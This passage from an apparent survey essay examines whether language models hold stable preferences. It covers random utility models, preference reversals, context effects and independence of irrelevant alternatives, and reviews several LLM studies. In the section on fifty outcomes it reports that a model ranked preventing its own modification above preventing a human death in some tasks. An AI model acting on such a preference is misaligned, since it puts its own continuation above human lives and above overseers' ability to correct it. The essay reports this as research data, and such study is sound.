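Mazeika and colleagues fit a mean and a spread for every outcome, as in Thurstone's Case III. In Thurstone's data, a wide spread meant that the pupils disagreed about a nationality. When a model answers with a single token, the program that samples the token adds noise of the same size to "A" and "B", whatever they stand for. A wide spread therefore can't mean that the model's impression of an outcome fluctuates from draw to draw.

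A wide spread indicates that comparisons with this outcome come out closer to even than its mean would suggest. The outcome's description may be vague, or its value may depend on what it is compared with. Letter bias can have the same effect when the two orders are pooled. All of these are stable features of the scores, and they would remain if the researcher read the scores directly instead of sampling answers. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* gives every item a spread of 1. This matches the equal noise of the sampling step, but any such irregularity then distorts the means instead of widening the spread.

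Unequal spreads also complicate the evidence against a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues tested a condition that holds when the noise is equal for all options. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The seven language models they tested violated this condition more than chance would explain. But suppose A, B and C have means of 1, 0 and −0.2, and C's spread is 3 while the other two have spreads of 0.5. A then beats B 92 percent of the time, B beats C 53 percent, and A beats C only 65 percent. These choices follow Case III exactly but still violate the condition, so the violations Chawla and colleagues found do not by themselves refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

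A cycle of preferences is harder to explain. In the Moral Machine dilemmas, gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In Case III, the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time whatever the spreads, so genuine majority preferences can't form a cycle.

If a model reasons before it answers, a fitted spread may be closer to what Thurstone had in mind. A model can find many arguments about an outcome such as AIs gaining the right to own property, which is on Mazeika's list. It may focus on the risks in one passage and on fairness in another, so the outcome would do well in some draws and badly in others. There is less to argue about in receiving $10. But the model discusses both options in the same passage, and an argument for one is often an argument against the other.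 That violates the assumption of Case III that the two impressions vary independently. If the passages divide into two opposing lines of argument, the distribution of impressions may also have two peaks instead of being a bell curve, as Thurstone suspected of his students' opinions.

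## Whether preferences survive a change of wording or task

The random utility model gives each option one value, which should show up however a researcher asks about it. Someone who would rather have a holiday than a television should also be willing to pay more for the holiday. Under this requirement, which psychologists and economists call procedure invariance, equivalent ways of asking must put the options in the same order. Noise can cause occasional mismatches between two methods, but if the mismatches all go in the same direction, at least one method is measuring something besides the value.

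### Bets that people choose but price lower

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found mismatches of this kind. The two psychologists showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with nearly equal average payoffs, such as these:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
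| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the safe bet about half the time but usually asked more for the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

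Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough. This hardly affects the price of the safe bet, which is worth almost its full $4, but it inflates the price of the long shot. On average, selling prices were $3.56 above the average payoff for the long shots and 7 cents below it for the safe bets. A second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets and buying prices, fits this account. Of the two responses, the size of the possible loss influenced only which bet people chose, and the size of the prize influenced only what they would pay.

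Could careless answers explain the reversals? Suppose each student has one true preference, which favours the safe bet with probability p, and misreports it at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the share of answers that favour the safe bet in both tasks and d the share that favour the long shot in both. Let b be the share that choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher, and c the share that do the opposite. Then

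p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)].

In the first experiment, b was 42.5 percent and c was 3.1 percent, so the formula gives a value of about 0.29 for p(1 − p). But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25 for any probability, so random error around a single preference can't produce these answers.

Even when fourteen students received long individual instructions and played the bets for money, eleven of them reversed at least once. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, one student had chosen the safe bet three times out of three, yet his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. A trader who owned both bets could sell him the long shot for 550 points, take it back in exchange for the safe bet he prefers, and then buy the safe bet back for 400. The trader would again own both bets, plus 150 of the student's points. Of eleven students who discussed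 their reversals with the experimenter, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this money pump, and two refused to change any answers.

### Choosing against matching

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared choice with matching, in which people adjust one option until it is exactly as good as another. One problem described two road safety programmes for Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents. One programme would reduce the deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. About two-thirds of the people who chose between the programmes took the one that saved more lives. Others saw the same figures without the $55 million and filled in the cost that would make the programmes equally good. Nearly all wrote a figure below $55 million,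 which implies that at $55 million they would have preferred the cheaper programme.

Tversky and his colleagues argued that people asked to choose tend to pick the option that is best on the most important attribute, because that is easy to justify, whereas matching forces them to weigh one attribute against the other. *The Prominence Effect in Healthcare Priority Setting* reports the same pattern among 1,348 people who took the role of health policy makers. Members of the Swedish public chose the treatment with the lower health risk 92 percent of the time, and experts did so 84 percent of the time, even after stating that the two treatments were equally good. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* adds that ratings give results between those of choice and matching.

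Mazeika and colleagues used only choices. If language models, like people, favor the most prominent attribute when choosing, a scale fitted to their choices will give that attribute too much weight, such as lives in a trade-off between lives and money. An easy check would be to also give the model a matching task, in which it states how much money would make two options equally good.

### Are preferences constructed or discovered?

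Many psychologists concluded from such results that people often have no existing preference for a researcher to reveal. People construct one when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different question produces a different preference. On this view, neither the choices nor the prices are the correct measurement.

Economists were slower to give up on stable preferences. In 1979, Charles Plott and David Grether tried to show that the reversals came from poor experimental method, but their own experiments reproduced them. Plott later proposed that people have underlying preferences but discover them only through practice, feedback and real incentives. John List's studies of collectors' markets in the early 2000s supported this view. List gave people a small item and offered to swap it for another of similar value. Inexperienced traders mostly kept what they had, but professional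 dealers swapped close to half the time, as one would expect if ownership didn't affect their preferences.

Experience does not always make preferences more consistent, though. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated their experiment with patrons of a Las Vegas casino and again found reversals. This may be because List's dealers trade collectibles for a living, whereas even regular gamblers rarely have to put a selling price on a bet. Practice seems to help most when both the goods and the task are familiar, but most of the outcomes on Mazeika's list are unfamiliar, and so is the task of comparing them.

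It is hard to say what would count as practice for a language model. A model that answers every question in a separate session gets no feedback and carries nothing over from one answer to the next, so its only experience is its training. More capable models, which have had more and better training, might at least answer more consistently when the task changes.

### The same choice in an essay, an article or a video script

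*LLMs Contain Multitudes*, which Filip Trhlik and four colleagues released in June 2026, reports evidence against that guess. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models and varied the task they gave the model. In the plain version, the model saw only the question. In the others, the prompt opened with a line such as "You are writing a reddit post", or named a news article, a school essay or a vlog script instead. A line after the options then told the model to reason within that task before answering. The models could write up to 768 tokens before choosing.

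In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues followed Kerche and colleagues in having language models compare countries. They used fifteen countries and six questions. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people, and the other two were about which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy. In every task, each model saw every pair twenty times in each order. For each question, they then tested whether two tasks produced different winners, pooling the results from all 105 pairs of countries. Across the five models, 37 percent of these tests showed a significant shift.

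For Llama 3.3 70B they repeated the experiment with reworded prompts and with other temperatures, which allows a direct comparison:

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant shift |
|---|---|
| Task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

At the threshold they used, about 5 percent of comparisons would be significant by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect and rewording had hardly any. The rewording was mild, such as replacing "writing" with "composing" in the Reddit prompt, and a bolder paraphrase might have had a larger effect. Even this rewording had some effect on individual countries. In a separate test of ranks, 9 percent of the results differed significantly between wordings, compared with 36 percent between tasks.

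Each task had only one prompt, so a stray word could have caused the differences between tasks, and repeated draws from the same prompt could not rule this out. The results from the reworded prompts make it unlikely. The table below shows how many places higher Llama ranked the countries of the Global North (seven mostly rich countries, including Canada and Switzerland) than those of the Global South, averaged over the four questions of taste. The largest possible gap is 7.5 places.

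| Task | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| News article | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Reddit post | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| School essay | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Vlog script | 0.7 | 1.0 |

All five models moved towards the Global South in the vlog script and towards the Global North in the plain question, relative to their own averages. Kerche and colleagues used plain questions in their audit of ChatGPT. If ChatGPT behaves like these five models, they measured it near the northern end of its range. The plain question is also less neutral than it looks, since the models answered it in a formal style, much like a school essay.

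Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, shifted in 33 of 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, in only 15. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the more capable models were not always steadier. The reasoning did not cause the shifts either. When Llama 3.3 70B had to answer immediately, the number of significant comparisons rose from 22 to 41, partly because its answers became more consistent, which made small differences easier to detect. The gap between North and South moved less than before.

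### Fifty outcomes

Trhlik and colleagues also tested the claim that a model has a single scale of utilities. They selected 50 outcomes of the kind Mazeika and colleagues used, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved, and an AI stopping its own shutdown. They presented all 1,225 pairs to each model in every task and fitted Thurstone's model separately for each task.

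The overall order hardly changed. The rankings from any two tasks had an average correlation of 0.96. Yet 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. These figures are compatible because a rank correlation allows more movement than it appears to. For n outcomes and a correlation of ρ, the average squared change in rank is

(1 − ρ)(n² − 1) / 6.

With 50 outcomes and a rank correlation of 0.96, the mean squared change in rank is about 17, as it would be if every outcome moved about four places. The average move was 2.5 places, because a few outcomes moved far and many didn't move at all. A model that always ranks nuclear war below a small debt, and a small debt below saving a life, will produce a high correlation however much it reorders the outcomes in which lives are saved.

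The rankings of human lives and animals shifted most. About 24 percent of the rank comparisons for human lives and 34 percent of those for animals were significant, compared with 7 percent for world events such as nuclear war. Shifts were 39 percent larger in comparisons that involved the Reddit post than in the rest. For six of the seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the vlog script and for none in the other three tasks.

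Exchange rates, the ratios of two fitted values, varied still more. Averaged over the models, the highest of the five rates for the median pair of outcomes was 2.47 times the lowest. The figure was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.68 for Claude. The monetary value of a human life typically varied by a factor of about 1.9.

Some of this spread must be sampling error, because five noisy estimates would differ even if the true rate were the same in every task. In that case, a random error of 10 percent in each estimate would typically put the highest about a quarter above the lowest. Errors would have to be around 40 percent to produce a factor of 2.47 alone, which seems too large when each outcome appeared in 980 answers per task, unless the fitted value in the denominator is close to zero. But the controls for wording and temperature covered only the countries, so there is no direct measure of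 how much the exchange rates would have varied without a change of task.

### Why Mazeika's checks found stability

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results held when the prompts changed. They translated the prompts into six other languages, added typing errors and odd capitals, rephrased the question, and replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also put the question after long records of unrelated software work. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across all these versions.

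These results are compatible because all of these changes, even adding pages of computer code before the question, leave the model with the same task of saying which state of the world it prefers. Trhlik and colleagues changed the task itself, and on the country questions they too found that rewording it mattered much less than changing it.

Whether preferences appear robust also depends on the statistic. Mazeika and colleagues reported correlations over a whole list of outcomes, and by that measure the correlation of 0.96 that Trhlik and colleagues found would have counted as evidence of robustness. A robustness check for exchange rates between lives would have to compare those rates directly.

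Mazeika and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the prompt made a large difference. They began the question with a line such as "You are Joe Biden" and fitted a scale for each politician the model imitated. The scales for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13. Because the model was imitating other people, this difference is not evidence that its own values are unstable. A request for a Reddit post is harder to classify, because it names no other person but does suggest a voice and an audience.

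### A division of money under another name

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models play the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. The payoffs are explicit, so it is easier to see what stays the same when the description of a choice changes. A purely selfish player would keep everything, but most of the models offered close to an even split.

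Economists often describe such generosity as a dislike of inequality. If a player keeps x dollars out of 100, and x is at least 50, a standard formula for the player's utility is

U = x − β[x − (100 − x)],

where β is the cost of each dollar by which the player ends up ahead. Keeping one more dollar puts the player two dollars further ahead, so it adds 1 − 2β to the utility. A player with β below 0.5 keeps everything, and one with β above 0.5 splits the money evenly. Cook and colleagues estimated that the models' aversion to inequality was stronger than people usually show in experiments.

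The models' preference changed when the decision was presented as a currency exchange, shifting towards keeping more for themselves. Switching from the first to the third person also changed their answers systematically, whereas giving them a persona had less effect. In a longer task, where the models had to accept or reject a series of job offers, their choices were less consistent and harder to explain by any fixed degree of patience.

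An economist who estimated β from the ordinary version alone would badly mispredict the model's choices in the version with currencies. But the model hasn't clearly contradicted itself, because the new description hides the fact that the decision affects another person, and without that fact a player has no reason to consider fairness. Cook and colleagues also found that models sometimes drew on the economics literature in their reasoning. A model that recognises the dictator game may be repeating what people are known to do in it, and the new description makes the game harder to recognise.

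### Changed preference or changed question

A shift in answers between two tasks is evidence against a stable preference only if both tasks test the same preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students knew that their choices and their prices concerned the same bets, which is why the money pump embarrassed most of them. But a speechwriter can praise Leeds on Monday and Bristol on Tuesday without changing their mind about where to live. A model that favours Brazil in a vlog and France in an essay may likewise be adapting its answer to each format.

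The question about life expectancy tests this reading, since the correct answer is the same on Reddit as in a school essay, but 16 of the 50 comparisons on that question still shifted significantly. The shifts seem to have been small. In Llama 3.3 70B, for example, every northern country stayed above every southern one in all five tasks. But a different audience doesn't justify getting a fact wrong, so at least part of the effect looks like unreliability.

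Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether the model's preferences changed or its guess about what the user expects did. They argue that their conclusion holds either way. They are right if the goal is to predict how a product will behave, because the product always runs within some task. But attributing values to the model requires knowing which of the two changed.

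An experiment could separate the two by asking two questions within each task. One asks which outcome the Reddit post should favour. The other, in a separate session with the same opening line, asks which outcome the model would bring about if the decision were its own and would not appear in the post. Suppose the model's logit score for outcome A is 1 point above its score for B when the question is plain, and 1 point below when it has to give a verdict in the post. The two explanations then predict different answers to the second question:

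| Explanation | Plain question | Verdict in the post | Own decision, same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model suits the post to its readers | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| The task changes the preference | +1 | −1 | −1 |

A result of 0 would mean that each accounts for half of the shift. The second question needs a fresh session because a model that has just argued for B may stick to it, just as earlier ratings in the prompt altered later ones in Marks and Vollberg's experiment. Each cell also needs several wordings. As a further check, the prompt could state that the readers favour A or that they favour B. If the model is only catering to its readers, this should change the verdict in the post but not its own decision.

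The phrase "if the decision were its own" is the weak point. A model trained to please its users may respond to it as another request with an expected answer, and the same guess about what the user expects could then shape both columns. Stating in some prompts that the user hopes for A, and in others that the user hopes for B, would at least show how far such guesses can move the answer.

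## Whether adding an option changes the choice between the others

A person's choice between two options can change when a third is added. If each option has a fixed value, someone who prefers soup to salad should still prefer it after learning that the kitchen also has an omelette. A scale built from paired comparisons can predict choices from longer lists only if adding options leaves the preferences between the others roughly unchanged.

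### Luce's axiom and the two buses

Luce's choice axiom of 1959 relates choices from a long list to choices from a short one. Let S be a list of options and R a shorter list taken from it. The probability of choosing x from S is the probability that the choice from S falls somewhere in R, times the probability of choosing x when only R is on offer:

P(x from S) = P(R from S) × P(x from R).

The same equation holds for any other option y in R. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(R from S):

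P(x from S) / P(y from S) = P(x from R) / P(y from R).

The odds of x against y are therefore the same in every list that contains both, which is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If 60 percent of customers order tea, 30 percent coffee and 10 percent water, and the water runs out, the axiom predicts 67 percent for tea and 33 percent for coffee, which is still 2 to 1. The odds give each option a strength v. One option is assigned a strength of 1, and every other option's strength is its odds against that one. The probability of choosing x is then v(x) divided by the sum of the strengths of all the options on the list, which is the multinomial logit with v = exp(V).

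Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company paints half of its buses blue. Nobody cares about the colour, so all three options have the same strength and the axiom predicts that a third of commuters will choose each. This would mean that a third of drivers switch to the bus because some buses were repainted. The sensible forecast is that half of commuters still drive and a quarter take each bus, so the odds of car against red bus should rise from 1:1 to 2:1.

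The economist Gérard Debreu had made the same objection in 1960, using records as his example. Suppose someone picks a Debussy quartet three times out of five when it is paired with either of two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. By the axiom, they would pick Debussy only three times out of seven when all three records are on offer, so adding the second Beethoven recording would make them more likely to pick Beethoven than Debussy.

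Thurstone's Case V also fails here, because it treats a person's impressions of the options as independent. Under that assumption, three options with equal means and equal spreads each win a third of the time. But the impressions of the two buses are correlated, since whatever makes a commuter favour the red bus on a particular morning also makes them favour the blue one.

### Similar options, decoys and compromises

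A new option tends to take most of its share from the options it resembles, and this can change which option comes first. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) describes the effect as dividing the loyalty of potential customers. If 60 percent of customers prefer B to A, and a near-copy of B takes half of B's customers, A comes first with 40 percent.

Amos Tversky tested this similarity effect in 1972. Eight subjects chose repeatedly among dot-filled squares, among college applicants and among gambles, from pairs and from sets of three in which two options were alike. When subjects judged which square had the most dots, adding a third option left the odds between the other two roughly unchanged. For applicants and gambles, it lowered the odds of choosing the option it resembled over the other. Tversky explained this by elimination by aspects, in which people pick a feature at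 random, favouring more important ones, discard every option that lacks it, and repeat until one is left. A commuter who starts with "runs on a timetable" discards the car and then picks a bus by colour, which gives the sensible shares of half for the car and a quarter for each bus.

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found an effect in the opposite direction in 1982, known as the attraction effect. Suppose one laptop costs £400 and runs for six hours, and another costs £600 and runs for ten. A third costs £650 and runs for nine, so it is worse than the £600 laptop in both respects but still has a longer battery life than the £400 one. Almost nobody should buy the third laptop, and adding it should not affect the choice between the other two. But in choices between products such as cars, beers and television sets, Huber and his colleagues found that adding a decoy of this kind increased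 the share of the option that was better than the decoy in every respect.

In 1989 Itamar Simonson showed that products also tend to gain share when they become the middle option, which is called the compromise effect. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) describes an example with cameras. One group split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When a second group could also choose an expensive, high-quality camera, about half took the mid-priced one and the rest split about evenly between the other two. The odds of choosing the mid-priced camera over the cheap one thus rose from even to about 2 to 1.

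The attraction and compromise effects may need different explanations. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), a model that adds up each option's ranks on several attributes can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect. Suppose the cheap camera ranks first on price and third on quality, the expensive one ranks third on price and first on quality, and the middle one ranks second on both. The middle camera's weighted average rank is 2 whatever the attributes' weights. The other two cameras' averages add up to 4, so at least one of them matches or beats the middle camera.

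The attraction effect is a bigger problem for random utility models than the bus example. If every option has a fixed value plus noise that doesn't depend on the menu, adding an option can't raise the share of any existing one, a condition called regularity. The bus example violates IIA but not regularity, so a better model of the noise can accommodate it. A decoy that raises another option's share violates regularity, so no model with fixed values and menu-independent noise can accommodate it, and the value itself seems to depend on the menu.

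It is less clear how often the attraction effect occurs outside the laboratory. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that the effect appeared when numbers described the products, but mostly vanished when people saw pictures or experienced the products themselves. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn found a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people are torn between the two main options and notice that one of them beats the decoy. Giving a language model a list of numbers resembles the conditions in which the effect is strongest.

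### How economists check for constant odds

Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published a test of the axiom in 1984. A researcher first fits the multinomial logit to everyone's choices, then drops everyone who chose the blue bus, say, and refits the model as if that option had never existed. If the odds are constant, both fits estimate the same weights. For a single weight b, the test statistic is

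H = (b from the reduced data − b from the full data)² / (variance of the first − variance of the second).

Suppose the weight on cost is −0.40 with a standard error of 0.03 in the full data, and −0.50 with a standard error of 0.05 in the reduced data. Then H is 0.01/0.0016, or 6.25. If the axiom held, H would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so the test rejects the axiom.

The test's denominator is computed from estimated variances and can come out negative. In simulations published in 2007, Simon Cheng and Scott Long found that tests of this kind often rejected true models at the wrong rate, even in large samples. The test could also miss a decoy that shifted everyone's choices by the same amount, because everyone in the data saw the full menu, including the people who remain after the blue-bus riders are removed.

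When the test fails, economists can use the nested logit, which groups similar options into nests. A parameter λ measures how different the options within a nest are from one another. If the car and both buses have equal values and the buses share a nest, the share of drivers is

P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ).

With λ = 1, the buses count as separate options and a third of commuters drive. With λ = 0.5, 41 percent drive, and the share approaches one half as λ approaches zero. Adding an option doesn't change the odds between two others in the same nest, but it can change the odds between options in different nests. The researcher can estimate λ from the data but has to decide beforehand which options belong in the same nest.

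Multinomial probit avoids that decision by using Thurstone's bell curves and keeping the correlations that Case V leaves out. If the random terms of the two buses have a correlation of 0.9, 45 percent of commuters still drive. But each pair of options adds a correlation to estimate, so the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of options. Neither model can represent the attraction effect, because both satisfy regularity.

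### Why paired comparisons cannot settle it

In 1977 the psychologist John Yellott studied models like Thurstone's in which the noise is independent and has the same shape for every option. He showed that, for menus of three or more options, such a model gives the same choice probabilities as Luce's axiom only if the noise follows the Gumbel distribution. For pairs alone, other distributions also reproduce Luce's formula exactly, so even unlimited paired comparisons could not establish that the noise is Gumbel.

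Yellott also gave an intuitive reason to favour the Gumbel distribution. Offering people five identical cups of tea and five of coffee, instead of one of each, should not change how many choose tea. Among models with independent noise, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this. If the noise follows a bell curve, the more popular drink is chosen more often as the number of cups of each increases.

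Luce's model and Case V make similar predictions for small menus. If A beats B 75 percent of the time, A beats C 75 percent of the time, and B and C split evenly, both models fit these results exactly. When all three are offered, Luce's model predicts that A wins 60 percent of the time and Case V predicts 62 percent. Both predictions assume that each option's value stays the same when the third is added. Paired choices cannot confirm this, because a respondent who always chose B from the full menu could have given the same paired answers.

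Mazeika and colleagues collected only paired comparisons. Even if they had asked about all 124,750 pairs, the answers would not show which outcome a model chooses when offered three at once.

### Why a longer menu is a different prompt

A language model that answers with one token seems to satisfy the axiom automatically. As the softmax rule implies, the odds of "A" against "B" in a given prompt are

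P(A) / P(B) = exp( [u(A) − u(B)] / τ ),

where u is the logit score and τ the temperature. No other token's score appears in the formula. A high score for "C" reduces the probabilities of "A" and "B" in the same proportion.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds automatically only for tokens within one prompt. To offer a third option, a researcher has to add a line of text, and the model then computes all its scores again from the new prompt. The gap between the scores for "A" and "B" may change, so whether IIA holds across the two prompts has to be tested. The test requires running both prompts, because dropping the "C" answers from the longer prompt's data leaves the odds of "A" against "B" in that prompt unchanged.

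*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that models repeatedly violated the axiom on questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. In its illustration, a model asked how important family is answers "very important" 84 percent of the time and "not very important" 7 percent. If the answer "not at all important", which the model hardly ever chooses, were removed, the figures might be 75 and 15 percent. The odds of "very important" against "not very important" would then fall from 12:1 to 5:1. This would also violate regularity, because including the unpopular answer raises the share of "very important".

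### Twelve models and a dominated portfolio

Buchanan and Foster used both the short and the long prompt in their investment portfolio experiment. The third portfolio had a lower expected return and a higher risk than both of the others, so it gave no reason to favour either of them. It differed in this from a classic decoy, which is worse than only one of the other options.

This was one of several tests of whether the models' choices fit a stable set of values. All twelve models satisfied monotonicity, always preferring a portfolio that was better on both return and risk. Their choices were also nearly transitive. When two choices implied a third, the models made the implied choice in 85.7% of cases (Claude 4.5 Haiku) to 100% (four models). Random answers would match the implied choice about 50% of the time.

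The models did much worse on IIA. Buchanan and Foster compared the log odds of A against B with and without the third portfolio, after correcting for position, and called the difference D. Their index is

IIA index = 2 / (1 + exp|D|).

The index equals 1 if adding the option does not change the odds between the others. Rearranging the formula gives the factor by which the odds changed, 2/index − 1, so an index of 0.5 means a threefold change. A change of that size could raise one option's share from 50 percent to 75 percent, but it would lower a 99 percent share only to 97 percent.

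The odds factors below are approximate because they come from applying this formula to each model's average index. The last column expresses the shift in log odds as a change in expected return. It divides the shift by the model's scale, which is how much the model's logit gap grows for each percentage point of value.

| Model | IIA index | Odds changed by a factor of | Equivalent in return (points) |
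|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
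| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 15 | 1.8 |

The two measures rank the models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B has the best index and Gemma 4 the worst, but the same change in return moves Gemma's scores about forty times as far as Llama's. Measured in return, the irrelevant portfolio shifted Llama's valuation more than twice as much as Gemma's. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a model's probabilities will move, but a poor one to which model has steadier values. Raising the temperature would improve every model's index without making any model more consistent.

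Sampling error also lowers the index for the Claude and OpenAI models, for which Buchanan and Foster used 50 draws per three-option prompt. If the true split is 80–20, the odds estimated from two separate sets of 50 draws typically differ by a factor of about 1.5. Averaging over different orders reduces this error but does not remove it.

Buchanan and Foster also offered the models two identical portfolios. A model should then answer "A" and "B" equally often. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, with an average split of about 58 to 42, while GPT-4o gave one letter more than 99 percent of the time. Position also affected choices between different portfolios. According to the paper's appendix, the seven open-weight models chose the same position in both orders for 14 percent of the pairs that involved a trade-off between risk and return, and for 42 percent of the pairs that were equally good according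 to the fitted formula. Position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both counts. These results contradict Buchanan and Foster's argument in the main text that the label bias has no economic consequences because it decides the answer only when the portfolios are the same.

They also suggest that label bias and violations of IIA have a common cause, since models with one often have the other. Part of this pattern is an arithmetic effect, because a large scale lowers both indices. The pattern also has clear exceptions, since Gemma 2 has little label bias but a low IIA index, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has the reverse.

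Training can reduce the effect, at least for this task. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards very low risk aversion and got an IIA index of 0.355. When they also penalised several inconsistencies, including changes in the odds after a dominated option was added, the index rose to 0.948. The scale had increased slightly, so a smaller scale cannot explain the improvement.

### The Jev study

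In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that reads a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, by the company's founder (Almeida, 2026), presents it as a tool for automating decisions within software. Such software might compare probabilities from one list with probabilities from another, which makes sense only if adding an option doesn't change the odds between the others.

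Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, used 299,463 calls to Jev to test whether adding an option changes its choice between the others. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. They are affiliated with AltSlate Labs, not TypeSafe. The paper mentions no connection between the two companies, but it also has no statement of competing interests.

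Rajput and colleagues gave Jev classification tasks, such as identifying what a bank customer is asking about, which have correct answers and don't involve preferences. For each text, they offered Jev the correct label and the strongest wrong label, then added a third. They focused on 647 texts for which both original labels had a real chance of being chosen, and used a statistic that subtracts the variation between identical calls.

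Every kind of added label changed the odds between the original labels. Even a label from an unrelated field, which received at most 0.1 percent of the probability, typically changed them by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.3. Jev's top choice changed in only 5 to 6 percent of the banking texts, unless the new label was a paraphrase of the wrong label. A label that resembled the wrong label took probability from it, as in Tversky's similarity effect, and did not make it more attractive.

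Like the blue bus, the paraphrase in this experiment nearly duplicates an existing option. The table shows the average probabilities before and after Rajput and colleagues added the paraphrase, along with the predictions of Luce's axiom and elimination by aspects.

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| After | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |
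| Luce's axiom | 0.488 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |

Jev violates IIA here, but sensibly, because the correct label keeps almost all its probability when the paraphrase is added. Kev-4B, a smaller model that scores each option separately, nearly satisfies IIA, so the correct label loses probability. Not every violation of IIA is an error. Adding a second name for one of two banking labels should change the odds between them, although adding an unrelated news topic should not.

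Longer lists distorted the odds more. With 255 options, most from unrelated fields, the odds typically changed by a factor of 2.8, and on average they moved against the correct label. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the effect of the list, but the option with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often. Rajput and colleagues also tested a small general language model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, with all the options in its prompt. Adding one option typically changed its odds by a factor of two to three, in the same range as many of Buchanan and Foster's results.

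In *Rigel-Ladon*, Intel researchers Khan, Tiwari and R (2026) repeated the test on Laya, an open model of the same type. They built each long menu by adding options to a shorter one, so the question stayed the same. Each time the number of options doubled, the odds of the correct option against a fixed rival rose by a factor of 1.3 to 8, depending on the task and the version of the model.

Khan and colleagues then tried to predict Laya's answers to long menus from its answers to pairs. The predicted accuracy was within 4.7 percentage points of the actual accuracy, but the predicted probabilities were off by 9 to 23 points. Answers to pairs may therefore predict fairly well how often a model will choose correctly from a longer list, but not how strongly it will favour an option. Similarly, Buchanan and Foster observed that the models' rankings were more stable than the strength of their preferences.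 Preferences could still behave differently from classifications, because there may be no correct answer to keep the ranking stable.

### Decoys for models that choose products, tools and roads

Before these tests, *Instructed to Bias* (2023) had applied the decoy design of Huber and his colleagues to language models, and found a stronger effect in models trained to follow instructions than in models without that training. A model could reproduce the result of a famous experiment because its training data described the experiment, so *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) uses newly written products to test attraction and compromise in "digital twins", models that imitate particular consumers.

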